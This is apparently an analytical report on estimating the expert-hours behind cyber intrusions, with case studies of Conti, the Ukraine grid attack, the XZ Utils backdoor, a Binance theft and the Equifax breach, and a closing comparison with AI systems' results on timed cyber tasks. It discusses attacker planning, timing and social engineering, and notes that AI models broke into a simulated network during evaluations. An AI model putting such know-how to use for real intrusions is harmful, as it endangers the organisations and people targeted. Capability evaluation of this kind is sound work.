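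Suppose an access broker spends 500 hours collecting 100 working logins and sells one to a ransomware group. Each login took an average of five hours, but the buyer's records show only a payment. If 90 of the logins turn out to be worthless, the average rises to 50 hours per useful login. An estimate of the labor behind the whole intrusion should include the broker's hours, but an estimate of what the buyer must be able to do should not.

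Conti relied on much more outside labor. It used Emotet, malware whose team had more than 50 coders, according to Krebs on Security. Fifty coders working full time would put in 100,000 hours a year. Attributing all of those hours to Conti's 516 listed victims would add 194 hours each and raise the estimate from 314 to 508 hours per victim. That estimate is too high if Emotet also served other groups, and an evaluator who attributed all of Emotet's labor to each group would count the same hours several times.

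State contractors also buy help. BfV reports that i-Soon seems to have bought stolen logins on the black market, and HarfangLab thinks i-Soon got its Linux malware from partners. The company advertised a stock of unknown software flaws, but HarfangLab judges that it had no team of its own to develop exploits. Sometimes the customer did part of the work. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges that in May 2017 a Chinese police officer gave i-Soon the administrator's username and password for a newspaper's website. The department doesn't say how the officer got them or how long it took.

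### RAND's classes beside real payrolls

RAND's five classes of operation range from about 30 hours of labor to 6 million. They are stipulated categories, not measurements, but are still useful to compare with the payrolls. A syndicate operation in RAND's third class represents about 6,700 hours, more than 20 times the estimate of 314 for Conti. Both figures can be right, because RAND's describes what ten experienced people could put into one operation, while Conti's is an average over hundreds of victims, many of which may have been easy to break into. The 162,000 hours of Mango's staff are close to the 200,000 for a standard operation by a leading state, but Conti spread them over more than 500 organizations.

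Conti's entire staff could have worked about 13,500 hours on one target in a month, twice the benchmark for a syndicate. In an ordinary week, the group probably ran many operations that belonged in a lower class.

The top class's 6 million hours also include work that doesn't belong in a count of cyber expert-hours, because its 1,000 people include experts in recruiting human sources and in physical operations. The total leaves out the decades of earlier work the state put into building the infrastructure and access that the operation depends on.

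### When more people shorten a campaign

Adding people speeds up work that attackers can divide. Ten callers can get through a list of phone numbers in about a tenth of the time one would need, and two teams can attack two companies at once. Working in shifts also helps, because someone can respond when a victim opens an email at night.

Adding people helps less when each step depends on the one before. If an intruder needs an administrator's password, no one on the team can use the access it gives until someone has found it. Suppose an intrusion takes one person 60 hours, of which 20 must be done in sequence and 40 can be divided evenly, and each additional member adds an hour of meetings for everyone on the team. Four people would then finish in 33 hours, but they would work 72 hours in total.

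| People | Working hours until finished | Total labor in hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 41 | 62 |
| 5 | 32 | 80 |
| 10 | 33 | 150 |

In this example, going from five people to ten nearly doubles the labor and makes the intrusion slightly slower. The figure for time lost to meetings is invented, but the leaks contain signs that coordination took up time in real groups too. Yoshikawa and colleagues found that Black Basta's leader sent 83,450 of the roughly 200,000 messages and took part in almost every conversation. More staff would have meant more questions for the same person. At Conti, Mango complained that the group sometimes left victims waiting half a day for an answer during negotiations, even though it had dozens of employees.

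Ransomware groups can limit coordination between teams because their victims are mostly independent. If one intrusion fails, the group loses one possible ransom and the other teams carry on. Attacks that need many intrusions to succeed at the same time are much harder to organize.

GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* examines an extreme case, an attack on the power grid that causes $100 billion in damage. The attackers would have to cut power to some 100 million people for about a week, roughly 10,000 times the disruption of any grid cyberattack so far. The paper considers two routes, physically damaging critical equipment and triggering a cascading blackout that the attackers then sustain. The limit on both routes seems to be the attackers' capacity to coordinate different skills in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets. No single technical problem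 blocks either route.

A rough calculation supports this. At Black Basta's 219 hours per victim, 100 targets would take about 22,000 hours, less than a seventh of what Mango's staff could work in a year. Grid operators are probably much harder targets, and the attackers would need people who understand power systems. But even at ten times the labor per target, the work would take about 219,000 hours, or 110 people working for a year. Several states could employ that many people. They would still have to keep their access to all the targets until the chosen day and have every team ready to act then. Hiring more people doesn't guarantee this and could make it harder, although groups of AI agents might be easier to coordinate than human teams.

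## Waiting, reconnaissance and preparation

Keeping access to a hundred grid operators until the day of an attack would take calendar time but very little labor. Most long operations probably include some such waiting, so estimating an operation's labor hours from its length requires knowing why it took that long.

### Why operations take so long

Attackers often have to wait for someone at the target to act, such as an employee opening an email, an administrator logging in, or a manager approving a change. Working faster doesn't make these people act sooner, but it does let attackers email more employees. If any employee will do, sending ten times as many emails could cut the average wait for the first response to about a tenth. This doesn't help attackers who need one particular person to act.

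Attackers may also go slowly on purpose, to avoid standing out from normal activity. A faster worker could plan each step sooner but couldn't safely act much sooner, because defenders would be more likely to notice.

Some attackers are ready but wait for orders or for a useful date, such as a holiday weekend. A faster worker would be ready earlier and then wait longer.

Finally, attackers may be busy with other victims. This delay comes from a shortage of labor, so more or faster workers could remove it completely.

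A victim who sees no activity for a week can't tell why. The attackers may have been waiting, or they may have been working on their own computers, building a tool to use against this victim.

### Reconnaissance and exploration

Reconnaissance here means learning about a victim before getting in, and exploration means learning about its network afterward. Dwell time includes only the exploration.

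Published accounts often use "reconnaissance" for both preparation before a break-in and dwell time, the period attackers spend inside the network. In the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid, the attackers began reconnaissance about six months ahead, according to Hunton's *NERC Report Highlights Lessons Learned from Ukraine Electric Utility Cyber Attack*. Claims Journal (2016) quotes a Ukrainian official as saying that the attackers had compromised the networks at least six months ahead. These are probably the same six months, most of them spent inside the networks. Treating the first figure as preparation and the second as dwell time would count the same period twice and give a total of a year.

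The distinction between exploration and reconnaissance also blurs when attackers break in more than once. A compromise of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in June 2026 gave the attackers no money but exposed who worked on the company's wallets. That exploration became reconnaissance for the next break-in, in September.

### The 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid

On December 23, 2015, attackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for several hours. The main public study is *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by SANS and E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's information-sharing center. The earliest dates in the timeline come from the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, whose findings SecurityWeek reported.

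| Date | Event | Work or waiting |
|---|---|---|
| May 2014 | Deceptive emails to staff at one of the utilities and to all six state railway operators | Work, shared among several targets |
| August 2014 | Similar emails to five regional governments and a state archive | Work on other targets |
| By about June 2015 | Attackers are inside the utilities' networks | Work, amount unknown |
| June to December 2015 | Attackers steal passwords, spread, reach the control systems and study the equipment | Work at first, then probably a mixture |
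| December 23, 2015 | Attacks begin within 30 minutes of one another | Work |

The operation lasted 19 months counting from the first emails, or about six months counting from the break-in. It isn't clear that the emails of May 2014 gave the attackers the access they used in 2015, so the longer figure may combine a failed attempt with a later, successful one.

One person working full time for six months could put in about 1,000 hours, but the attackers seem to have done some of the work quickly. According to eWeek's *Hackers Infiltrated Ukrainian Power Grid Months Before Cyber Attack*, they collected passwords immediately after getting in, and later moved quickly to the part of the network that controlled the grid. There they had to identify and understand each company's equipment, which could easily have taken weeks of skilled work because systems differ from one utility to the next.

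E&E News' *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert* describes attackers who took many months to get the passwords they needed and then lacked only a trigger. If this is right, they spent the last part of the six months waiting for a decision, but nobody outside the operation knows how long they waited. They could have been ready in September or on December 22.

The attack itself can't account for much of the labor, since even 20 people working on it for an hour each would add only 20 expert-hours.

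### The Bangladesh Bank theft

The thieves who stole from Bangladesh's central bank in 2016, for example, chose a useful date. They were already inside the bank's network when, on the evening of Thursday, February 4, they used its payment system to send fraudulent orders to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, where Bangladesh kept some of its reserves.

Friday and Saturday are the weekend in Bangladesh. When staff in Dhaka returned to work on Sunday, New York was closed. Monday was the Lunar New Year holiday in the Philippines, where much of the stolen money had gone. So the thieves had about four days when at least one of the institutions involved was closed or short of staff.

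We can learn a good deal about the thieves' planning from these dates, but almost nothing about how many hours they worked. If they were ready on a Tuesday, they would have waited two days for the weekend. If they also wanted that particular holiday, they might have been ready for months without working any more hours.

### The XZ Utils backdoor

XZ Utils is a file-compression package included in many Linux systems. For years, one volunteer, Lasse Collin, did most of the maintenance. Somebody using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years gaining Collin's trust, became a maintainer and added a backdoor. Because the project is public, *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) dates much of the operation to the day.

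| Date | Event | Work or waiting |
|---|---|---|
| October 29, 2021 | Jia Tan sends a first, harmless change | Work |
| February 7, 2022 | Collin accepts a change by Jia Tan into the project | 101 days, at least partly waiting for Collin |
| April 22 to June 22, 2022 | Two other people, probably invented, email the project, mostly to complain about slow progress | A little work |
| December 30, 2022 | Jia Tan adds changes without needing Collin to do it | Work |
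| January 2023 to February 2024 | Routine maintenance, and presumably work on the backdoor | Work, partly hidden |
| February 23, 2024 | Jia Tan adds the hidden code | Work |
| February 24 to March 9, 2024 | Two releases containing the backdoor, with repairs in between | Work in a hurry |
| March 28, 2024 | Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, reports the backdoor | End |

The whole operation took 881 days, or about 2.4 years. *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) gives 2.6 years, although its own start and end dates are also about 2.4 years apart. It dates the first malicious change to January 22, 2024, a month earlier than the table does.

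The invented users took little effort. The timeline lists seven of their messages over two months, none of which would have taken long to write. Collin apologized for the slow pace and mentioned long-term mental health issues. By the end of June 2022, he was describing Jia Tan as practically a co-maintainer.

Public contributions give a rough measure of Jia Tan's activity. *Analysis on who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for* (Colomar, 2024), a thread on a security mailing list, counts 690 commits (recorded sets of changes) by Jia Tan across all versions of the project. *Beneath the Mask* (Nealon, 2025) covers only the main version and attributes 17.38% of its 2,854 commits, or about 496, to Jia Tan.

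Any estimate of the hours depends on a guess about how long a commit took. One person working full time for 881 days would have about 5,000 hours available.

| Assumed time per commit | Hours for 690 commits | Active share of one person |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 170 | 3% |
| 1 hour | 690 | 14% |
| 4 hours | 2,760 | 55% |

The estimates in the lower rows of the table are probably too high for most commits, since a commit can be as small as a corrected typo. Przymus and Durieux found that Jia Tan contributed more documentation and translations than program code, and they suspect that Jia Tan used automatic translation or copied text from other projects.

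For the backdoor, however, a fixed time per commit gives far too low an estimate. Only eight commits contained malicious code, which at an hour each comes to eight hours. It is very unlikely that anyone designed, hid and tested such a complicated backdoor in a single working day. The attackers did that work on their own computers and published only the result. If it took 1,000 hours, it could have taken longer than everything Jia Tan did in public.

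The attackers also had to fit in with other people's schedules. Przymus and Durieux think Jia Tan timed the backdoor for upcoming releases of two Linux systems, Red Hat and Debian. Then, on February 29, 2024, a developer proposed a change to another program. The change would probably have defeated the attack, so the attackers now had a reason to hurry.

The attackers hoped to get into the machines of everyone who installed the software, so they did nearly all of their work before there was any victim. Debian added the first affected release to its development version on February 26, which was 31 days before Freund discovered the backdoor. An investigator who found it on a machine running that version would have measured a dwell time of at most a month.

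### The October 2026 Binance theft

On October 29, 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from Binance. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it. The timeline combines Binance's findings as reported in *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (The Straits Times, 2026) and *Binance CEO says 'months-long campaign' led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026).

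| Date | Event | Work or waiting |
|---|---|---|
| June | An engineer on the wallet team downloads a tampered tool. Binance notices and replaces the computer | Work, then waiting for someone to download it |
| June to September | Binance blocks other attempts during the year | Unknown |
| September | A second engineer, who is looking for a job, attends sham interviews and downloads a malicious assignment | Work, and waiting for the engineer |
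| September to October 20 | Attackers control the second engineer's computer | Unknown |
| October 20 | Attackers take over the computers of two wallet developers | Work |
| October 20 to 29 | No theft yet | Unknown |
| October 29 | The first theft takes four minutes, and transfers continue for nearly four hours | Work, much of it by software |

The operation lasted four to five months if counted from June, as Binance does. The Security Alliance, a group of cryptocurrency security specialists, dates the intruder's access to September, about eight weeks before the theft, according to EconoTimes' *SEAL Dates Binance Intrusion to September, About Eight Weeks Before Breach* (2026). Binance's first public statement, *Security Incident Update*, came the day after the theft and mentioned a compromised engineer's laptop but no activity in earlier months. Early reports of an incident may therefore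 be a poor source for its duration.

If the attackers got in eight weeks before the theft, they took nearly seven weeks to spread to the wallet developers' machines, whereas CrowdStrike's average breakout time for criminals is 29 minutes. A gap this large suggests that the attackers were studying Binance's systems, hiding or waiting, but it doesn't show which. In the nine days after October 20, five people working office hours could have worked about 250 hours between them, or they could have finished on the first day and waited for a suitable evening.

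The sham interviews needed people as well as software. The engineer attended at least two and met the supposed chief executive of a fake company. Somebody had to invent the company, play the roles and know enough about software to be convincing. For one candidate, that might take 10 or 20 hours, only some of which would count as expert-hours in hacking.

Binance also stopped 57 other suspected North Korean attempts in 2026. If each took 10 hours, the failures would add 570 hours, possibly much more than the successful interviews took. However, the same team may not have made all 57, and an attempt that only involves sending a standard file might take minutes.

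### Inferring the active share

The active share can be estimated from the days on which attackers left traces:

*active share = active days × hours per active day ÷ available working hours*

Suppose an investigator finds human activity on 12 days in three months, and the first and last traces on those days are three hours apart on average. That gives 36 hours, or about 7% of the roughly 500 working hours one attacker would have in that period. The attacker may have taken breaks during those three hours, and may also have worked before the first trace or after the last one.

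The time of day when someone commits code can help to distinguish a job from a hobby. In the same mailing-list thread as Colomar, Bachmeyer (2024) found that about 85% of Jia Tan's commits fell within the five hours after noon UTC, compared with the 21% expected if commits were spread evenly around the clock. Jia Tan also mostly took Sundays off. Bachmeyer suggests that the daily pattern reflects planning meetings in the morning, followed by ordinary work until the office closed.

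If one person had worked that whole five-hour window six days a week throughout the operation, the total would be about 3,800 hours. This isn't an estimate of the actual work, because the pattern would look much the same if Jia Tan had made only one quick commit each afternoon. Nealon notes that Jia Tan also contributed to other projects, so even if someone worked full-time under that name, not all of those hours went to XZ Utils.

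The share probably also changed over time. Without the 2024 commits, the concentration in those five hours rises to 91%, so Jia Tan worked at unusual times more often in the last few months. Bachmeyer calls this period "crunch time". A single average for the 881 days would not show that the work was light at first and heavier near the end.

Commit times are an uncertain guide to when Jia Tan worked. Colomar first took a few of them as evidence of Jia Tan's time zone, then realized they seemed to come from Collin's commits, which Jia Tan had reworked. Nealon points out that Jia Tan wrote one change in January 2022 that didn't enter the project until July, so the date a change was accepted may not show when the work was done. Bachmeyer considers the pattern of commit times a weak indicator and describes the analysis as a work in progress. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2024) suggests that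 several developers may have shared the name, in which case dividing by one person's working hours would be wrong.

Even accurate logs undercount labor because they don't record much of it. Collin wrote in June 2022 that Jia Tan had been "helping a lot off-list", although the project's public records showed little activity. Przymus and Durieux had no access to those private conversations or to the complete chat history. At Binance, the attackers removed traces of their first compromise, so the company's logs may also omit work done on its machines.

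Automation causes the opposite error. After the Binance theft, the thieves used about 12,000 wallets and moved money to a new one every 25 seconds, according to a blockchain analysis company cited by Greig. At that rate, 12,000 moves take 83 hours without a break. An investigator who counted every hour with a transaction would find an active share of almost 100%, but a few people supervising a program could have made all the transfers.

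If an investigator can exclude the automated actions, the remaining actions give a lower limit on the attackers' labor. For XZ Utils, guessing that each commit took one hour gives an active share of 14%, and hidden work on the backdoor could easily double that share.

### Speed, intensity and control

Attackers may have a more general reason to take their time. Maschmeyer (2021), in *The Subversive Trilemma*, argues that covert operations face a trade-off between three things:

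- Speed is the time from the start of an operation until it has an effect.
- Intensity is how severe the effect is for each target and how many targets it reaches.
- Control is how far the attackers control the target's systems and the effects they produce through them.

The argument starts from the fact that hackers act through their victim's own systems. As Maschmeyer explains in a shorter version of it for Lawfare, a victim who discovers the operation can end it fairly easily, for example by canceling passwords and removing the malicious software. The attackers therefore have to stay hidden at least until they achieve their effect. Both hiding and learning enough about an unfamiliar system to make it do what they want take effort. Attackers who hurry tend to achieve a smaller effect or lose control of it.

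Maschmeyer tests this on five major disruptive operations in the conflict between Russia and Ukraine. The 2015 grid attack seems to fit, because at least six months of access led to a few hours without power. The end of the XZ Utils operation may fit too. Software testers saw errors soon after the first backdoored release, and the attackers had to rush out a repaired version before the change that would shut them out. Haste may not have caused the errors, though, and Freund found the backdoor because it slowed down logins.

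Maschmeyer's later book applies the same idea to covert action in the Cold War, according to a review by Ewbank (2025). If spies without computers faced the same trade-off, slow typing can't be its main cause.

Healey (2022) objected that Maschmeyer ignored several key factors in concluding that cyber operations have limited strategic use. Maschmeyer (2022) replied that these operations can be used in many strategic settings, but always face the trade-off because they depend on secretly exploiting someone else's systems. They therefore tend to become less effective as the attackers' goals become more important and urgent.

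Another criticism matters more for estimating labor. An article in War on the Rocks, a website about military affairs, argues that US Cyber Command takes weeks or months over operations that could help in a crisis within hours. It blames the delay on an organization built around the patient habits of intelligence work, not on the technology. If that is right, letting junior officers approve operations could remove some of the waiting without anyone working faster.

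Both explanations are plausible, and the trade-off is only a tendency, with exceptions. Ransomware groups can move quickly partly because they need to stay hidden for only a day or so, unlike spies who want to stay for a year. Maschmeyer's argument is therefore most convincing for operations that need long secrecy or precise effects. Calendar time is also the least reliable guide to labor in those operations.

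### An attacker who works instantly

An attacker who did all of its own work instantly would still have to wait for employees to answer emails, for managers to approve changes, and for machines that restart only during a monthly maintenance window. If an operation takes *T* days and *D* of them are unavoidable waiting, this attacker would still need *D* days, so the operation could become at most *T ÷ D* times faster.

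If a 100-day operation includes 80 days of waiting that faster work can't shorten, it can be sped up by a factor of at most 1.25, because it would still take 80 days even if the labor took no time. A monthly maintenance window alone would delay an attacker who became ready on a random day by about 15 days on average.

| Case | Time taken | What the instant worker still waits for | Time remaining |
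|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine grid | About 6 months after the break-in | Staff logging in, and a decision to attack | Anywhere from days to nearly 6 months |
| Bangladesh Bank | Depends on when the thieves were ready | A weekend, or the same holiday | Up to a week, or up to a year |
| XZ Utils | 881 days | Collin's trust and the Linux release dates | Roughly 460 to 880 days |
| Binance | 4 to 5 months | An engineer who falls for the trick, and the interviews | Probably weeks, possibly months |

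The lower figure for XZ Utils is based on the assumption that the attackers needed the 427 days from the first change until Jia Tan could add changes directly, and the 34 days from the hidden code's appearance to its discovery. It is uncertain how they spent the 420 days in between. An instant worker could skip those days if the attackers spent them building the backdoor, but would save little time if they spent them strengthening Jia Tan's reputation or waiting for a good release date. On these assumptions, infinite speed would make the operation at most 1.9 times faster.

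A contributor can gain trust faster than Jia Tan did. Nealon looked for others who had quickly gained the power to approve their own changes, and found a legitimate newcomer to another project who had it within two months and became the main maintainer after meeting the previous one in person. An attacker who did the same would need less than the 460 days, but meeting in person would be a problem for anyone using an invented name, and a bigger one for an AI system.

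At Binance, the instant worker could gain much more by making many attempts at once. The attackers didn't need one particular engineer for the first step, so they could have held sham interviews with a hundred candidates in the same week. Each candidate would still take a few days to schedule the interviews and open the assignment. Only a limited number of engineers could reach the wallets directly, and every failed attempt would give Binance's security staff another chance to warn the rest.

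## A worked estimate for one documented breach

Equifax is an American credit bureau, which collects people's financial histories and sells reports on them to lenders. Between May and July 2017, attackers copied the names, birth dates and Social Security numbers of about 145 million Americans from its databases. The company's logs survived, and prosecutors later charged four members of the Chinese army, so the public record covers the dates, some of the people and some of what they did. That is enough to estimate the hours worked within a wide range, though the record doesn't include them.

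### The record

Two government documents supply most of the figures. *United States of America v. Wu Zhiyong* (2020) is the US Department of Justice's indictment. *Data Protection* (2018) is a report by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), which relied mainly on Equifax's own account. The Bloomberg article *The Equifax Hack Has the Hallmarks of State-Sponsored Pros* (September 2017) adds details from more than a dozen people familiar with the investigations.

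| Figure | Source | Caution |
|---|---|---|
| Four defendants | US Department of Justice | The charge also mentions "other persons known and unknown" |
| About 76 days | GAO | May 13 to July 29 is 77 days, and the indictment continues to July 30 |
| About 9,000 database queries | Both | Only some of them returned personal data |
| 51 databases | GAO | Only 3 belonged to the website the attackers broke into |
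| About 34 servers in nearly 20 countries | US Department of Justice | The attackers may have used them against other victims too |
| More than 30 backdoors | Bloomberg | The sources are anonymous |

The US Department of Justice's *Chinese Military Personnel Charged with Computer Fraud, Economic Espionage and Wire Fraud* notes that the indictment contains allegations. It also describes a three-month campaign, but the dates in the indictment span only 76 days. Four people working eight hours every weekday could put in about 340 more hours in three months (13 weeks) than in 76 days.

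The intrusion may have started earlier than the table shows. The attackers used a flaw in Apache Struts, free software for building web applications, which its developers had announced on March 7. On March 10, somebody scanned Equifax's systems, found the flaw in a website where people dispute errors in their credit reports, and gained enough access to run commands. GAO treats this as a separate incident from the one that began on May 13. Bloomberg reports that an "entry crew" got in first and later handed over to a more skilled team. If this was all one intrusion, it lasted about 140 days instead of 76, but the extra nine weeks may have involved only a few hours of work.

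### Step 1: the most the defendants could have worked

Four people working eight hours every weekday for 76 days would put in

*4 × 76 × 5/7 × 8 ≈ 1,740 hours*

The defendants probably worked some weekends. The indictment ties particular acts to about 11 dates, four of which fell on a weekend. Beijing is 12 hours ahead of Atlanta in summer, so a Sunday evening at Equifax could have been a Monday morning for the attackers. But two of the four dates were Saturdays, which would have been the weekend in Beijing too. If the defendants worked seven days a week, the ceiling rises to about 2,430 hours.

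The 11 dates are not a reliable basis for estimating the active share, because prosecutors chose these acts as examples. Four people working a full day on each date would put in 352 hours, or 20% of the ceiling, but that count leaves out any work done on other days. The longest gap between the dates, from May 13 to June 16, probably includes some of the "several weeks" that the attackers spent working out how Equifax had organized its databases, so a gap in the indictment isn't evidence that nobody was working.

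### Step 2: the queries

If each query took a person one minute, 9,000 queries would take 150 hours. One person working office hours would have had to send one about every three minutes for 11 weeks. Four people could have sent them by hand, but a script could also have sent hundreds at a time.

The queries must have varied widely in size and purpose. In one that the US Department of Justice lists, the attackers requested fewer than 1,000 Social Security numbers. But they took data on 145 million people with 9,000 queries, an average of about 16,000 people per query, so some queries must have returned far more than 1,000 records. Others only helped the attackers learn how the data was organized, such as one on the first day that listed the tables in a database.

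Neither the number of queries nor the amount of data is a good measure of labor, because one script can send many queries and a query that returns a million records needn't take longer to write than one that returns ten. If the attackers wrote 90 short scripts, each of which took ten minutes to write and sent 100 queries, they would have spent 15 hours instead of 150. The exact time of each query would help show which figure is closer, because several queries a second would indicate a script. Equifax may well have those times, since GAO reports that the attackers left the logs on Equifax's systems intact, and Bloomberg says that investigators reconstructed the individual commands.

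### Step 3: the rest of the work

Equifax's logs don't cover work the attackers did elsewhere, and the attackers set at least one of their rented servers to delete its logs daily. The table adds a range of hours for each kind of work. The counts come from the public record, but every conversion into hours is an assumption.

| Work | Evidence | Assumption | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
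| Queries | About 9,000 | From mostly scripted to one minute each | 15 | 75 | 150 |
| Studying the databases | 51 databases | 1, 4 or 10 hours per database | 51 | 204 | 510 |
| Tools, backdoors and downloads | Customized tools, more than 30 backdoors | Total guessed | 20 | 100 | 300 |
| Servers | About 34 | 0.5, 2 or 8 hours per server | 17 | 68 | 272 |
| Preparation | Public flaw, earlier scan | Total guessed | 10 | 40 | 160 |
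| Failed attempts elsewhere | None | None, 20 attempts at 5 hours, or 100 at 10 hours | 0 | 100 | 1,000 |
| **Total hours** | | | **113** | **587** | **2,392** |

The databases get the most hours in the central column because the attackers had to understand them before choosing what to steal. Bloomberg reports that the attackers analyzed dozens of databases to decide which held the most valuable data, and looked for information on specific people. Four hours per database is a guess, and the true average could be much lower if many of the databases had similar structures.

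The estimate includes few hours for preparation because other people had already done the hardest part. Nike Zheng, a security researcher in China, had discovered the flaw, and within a day of its announcement a free hacking tool included a way to exploit it. GAO says only that the people who gained access in March had exploit software from an unknown source.

The estimate of server hours could be too high for this victim, because the attackers may have already had some of the servers outside China from earlier operations. They leased those servers through resellers, which might have taken a few minutes or most of a day per server.

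The table leaves out whatever the attackers' employer did with the data afterward. MIT Technology Review's *The US says the Chinese military hacked Equifax. Here's how* quotes William Barr, then attorney general, as saying that such thefts could help China develop AI or choose targets for its spies. Two analysts working on the data for a year would add 4,000 hours, more than the high estimate for everything else. It is therefore reasonable to treat the use of the data as a separate operation, as long as the estimate makes this clear.

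### Step 4: the range and what moves it

Adding up the columns gives a central estimate of about 590 expert-hours and a range from 110 to 2,400. The central figure is two to three times the top-down averages for Black Basta and Conti, which is plausible for a theft from 51 databases.

The first three rows, which cover the work during the 76 days, total 379 hours in the central case, or 22% of the 1,740-hour ceiling. The low and high cases imply active shares of 5% and 55%. All three are possible, so the estimate is at least consistent with the dates, but almost any estimate under 1,740 hours would be.

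The full range assumes that all the guesses are wrong in the same direction. If the errors were independent, some would cancel out. A common shortcut is to take each input's distance from its central value, square these distances, add them up and take the square root. Doing this separately for the low and high values gives a range of about 370 to 1,600 hours. This is probably too narrow, and the full range is safer, because the errors are likely to be related. Attackers who are quick at writing scripts are probably also quick at setting up servers and making sense of databases.

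The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their central values.

| Input changed | Total with low value | Total with high value | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed attempts elsewhere | 487 | 1,487 | 1,000 |
| Studying the databases | 434 | 893 | 459 |
| Tools, backdoors and downloads | 507 | 787 | 280 |
| Servers | 536 | 791 | 255 |
| Preparation | 557 | 707 | 150 |
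| Queries | 527 | 662 | 135 |

Failed attempts affect the estimate most, and they are the only input with no evidence. The queries have the best evidence but affect the estimate least, so even a perfect record of the time spent on them would hardly narrow the range. A count of the other companies the same team tried to break into that spring would be more useful.

### How many people did the work

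Steps 2 to 4 don't use the number of attackers, which is an advantage because more or fewer than four people may have worked on the breach.

The figure could easily be higher. Prosecutors can charge only the people they have identified, and the indictment refers to others without naming them. If Bloomberg is right about the hand-off, there were two groups, and the four defendants may all have belonged to the second. Colleagues could also have rented the servers or written the tools without connecting to Equifax.

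But some of the four may have done very little. The US Department of Justice attributes none of the dated acts to Wu Zhiyong individually, and only one to Liu Lei, on the last day. This is weak evidence, because the listed acts are only examples and many of them refer only to "a conspirator". Most of the queries came from two internet addresses in China, but we can't infer the number of people from that, because several people can share an address and Wang Qian allegedly used at least two.

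If eight people worked on the breach, the ceiling doubles to about 3,470 hours. The 379 hours inside the network stay the same, so the active share falls from 22% to 11%. But if an evaluator had assumed four people and an active share of 22%, correcting the team size to eight would double the estimate to about 760 hours.

### Changing one condition at a time

**The attackers buy an exploit.** Suppose nobody had published the flaw, and the attackers bought an exploit that had taken the seller 1,000 hours to develop. If finding the seller and testing the exploit took them 10 hours, their own labor would rise from 587 to 597 hours. The total labor behind the breach, including the seller's, would rise to about 1,600 hours. The attackers would still spend 76 days inside Equifax. If all four instead developed the exploit themselves, working on nothing else, they would need about six more weeks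 before they could start.

**Equifax notices sooner.** The company had a device to inspect network traffic, but it couldn't inspect encrypted traffic because a digital certificate had expired. GAO says the certificate expired about 10 months before the breach, while the House Oversight Committee's *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018) says Equifax left it expired for 19 months. Either way, encrypted traffic went uninspected for nearly the whole intrusion. After an administrator replaced the certificate, Equifax noticed suspicious commands, and it took the website offline on July 30.

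Suppose the device had worked and Equifax had thrown the attackers out after a week. Assuming the attackers spread their work inside the network evenly over the 76 days, they would have done about 35 hours of it by then. Preparation, servers and failed attempts would bring the total to about 240 hours, and they would have taken a small part of the data at most. If they had found another way in and continued more cautiously, the work inside might have doubled and the time tripled, for a total of about 970 hours over 228 days. A more alert defender could therefore reduce or increase the attackers' labor, depending on whether the attackers gave up.

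Some defenses would mainly slow the attackers down. Equifax didn't limit how often anyone could query its databases, which GAO lists as a factor in the breach. A limit could have made the intrusion last months longer while adding very little labor, since a script can wait between queries.

**Attackers can reuse some of the work.** Suppose the attackers breach ten companies like Equifax. They spend 118 hours once, on the servers and half of the work on tools and backdoors, and repeat the other 469 hours for each company. The total is about 4,800 hours, or 480 per company. Reuse saves only 18% per company because the attackers must study each company's databases separately.

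The calendar time depends on how the attackers organize the work. Ten teams could rob all ten companies in the same 76 days. One team that robbed them one at a time would need 760 days. Four people who filled every idle hour with work on another victim could in principle finish in about 210 days.

| Case | Total hours | Hours per victim | Days inside networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central estimate | 590 | 590 | 76 |
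| Bought exploit, including the seller's work | 1,600 | 1,600 | 76 |
| Alert defender, attackers give up | 240 | 240 | 7 |
| Alert defender, attackers persist | 970 | 970 | 228 |
| Ten victims | 4,800 | 480 | 76 to 760 |

### What an estimate should report

"About 590 hours" isn't enough for anyone to use or check the estimate. At a minimum, an evaluator should report five things, which for the Equifax breach are:

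| Item | Equifax estimate |
|---|---|
| Boundary of the work | Preparation to the last download, with servers and failed attempts, but without discovering the flaw, developing the exploit or using the data |
| Skill level | Experienced intruders who already know their tools |
| Team | Four defendants, possibly with others |
| Active share | 22% of four people's office hours over 76 days (5% to 55%) |
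| Range | 110 to 2,400 expert-hours, with a central estimate of 590 |

The record rarely includes the attackers' skill level, so it is easy to overlook. In Bloomberg's account, the first group struggled to get past Equifax's firewalls, and the second group got around them with special tools. If the first group had continued alone, it might have needed thousands of hours or never reached the data, so an estimate for skilled attackers can't simply apply to beginners.

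Evaluators who agree on the facts can still reach different estimates, depending on which work they count. One who counts only the successful intrusion, and not the failed attempts, would report a central estimate of about 490 hours, with a range from 110 to 1,400.

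## Comparing intrusion labor with the task lengths AI systems can complete

Evaluators can compare an estimate such as the 590 expert-hours for the Equifax breach with AI systems' results in timed tests. By late 2026, the best systems could finish almost everything in AISI's timed suite, and two of them had broken into a simulated company network that AISI had built to resist attack. It is harder to estimate how many expert-hours of work they could complete in a real intrusion, because an hour of testing may involve quite different work from an hour of intrusion.

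### How evaluators put hours on a task

AISI maintains a suite of narrow cyber tasks, self-contained problems such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a website. It timed human experts on over a third of them and uses experts' estimates for the rest. The longest task takes 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. AISI has few human times for those six, so one unusually fast or slow expert could shift the times assigned to the longest tasks.

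AISI also sorts the tasks by the experience they require, so evaluators can compare skill as well as hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses 70 of the 96 tasks. Of these, 18 need little more than a technical background, and eight typically need ten or more years in security.

AISI reports time horizons at 80% success, and the figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 16 minutes. In February 2026, AISI estimated that horizons had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. Evaluators can locate a horizon only if some tasks are long enough for the system to start failing, and AISI had no tasks that long for Mythos Preview, which solved all six of the longest on every attempt.

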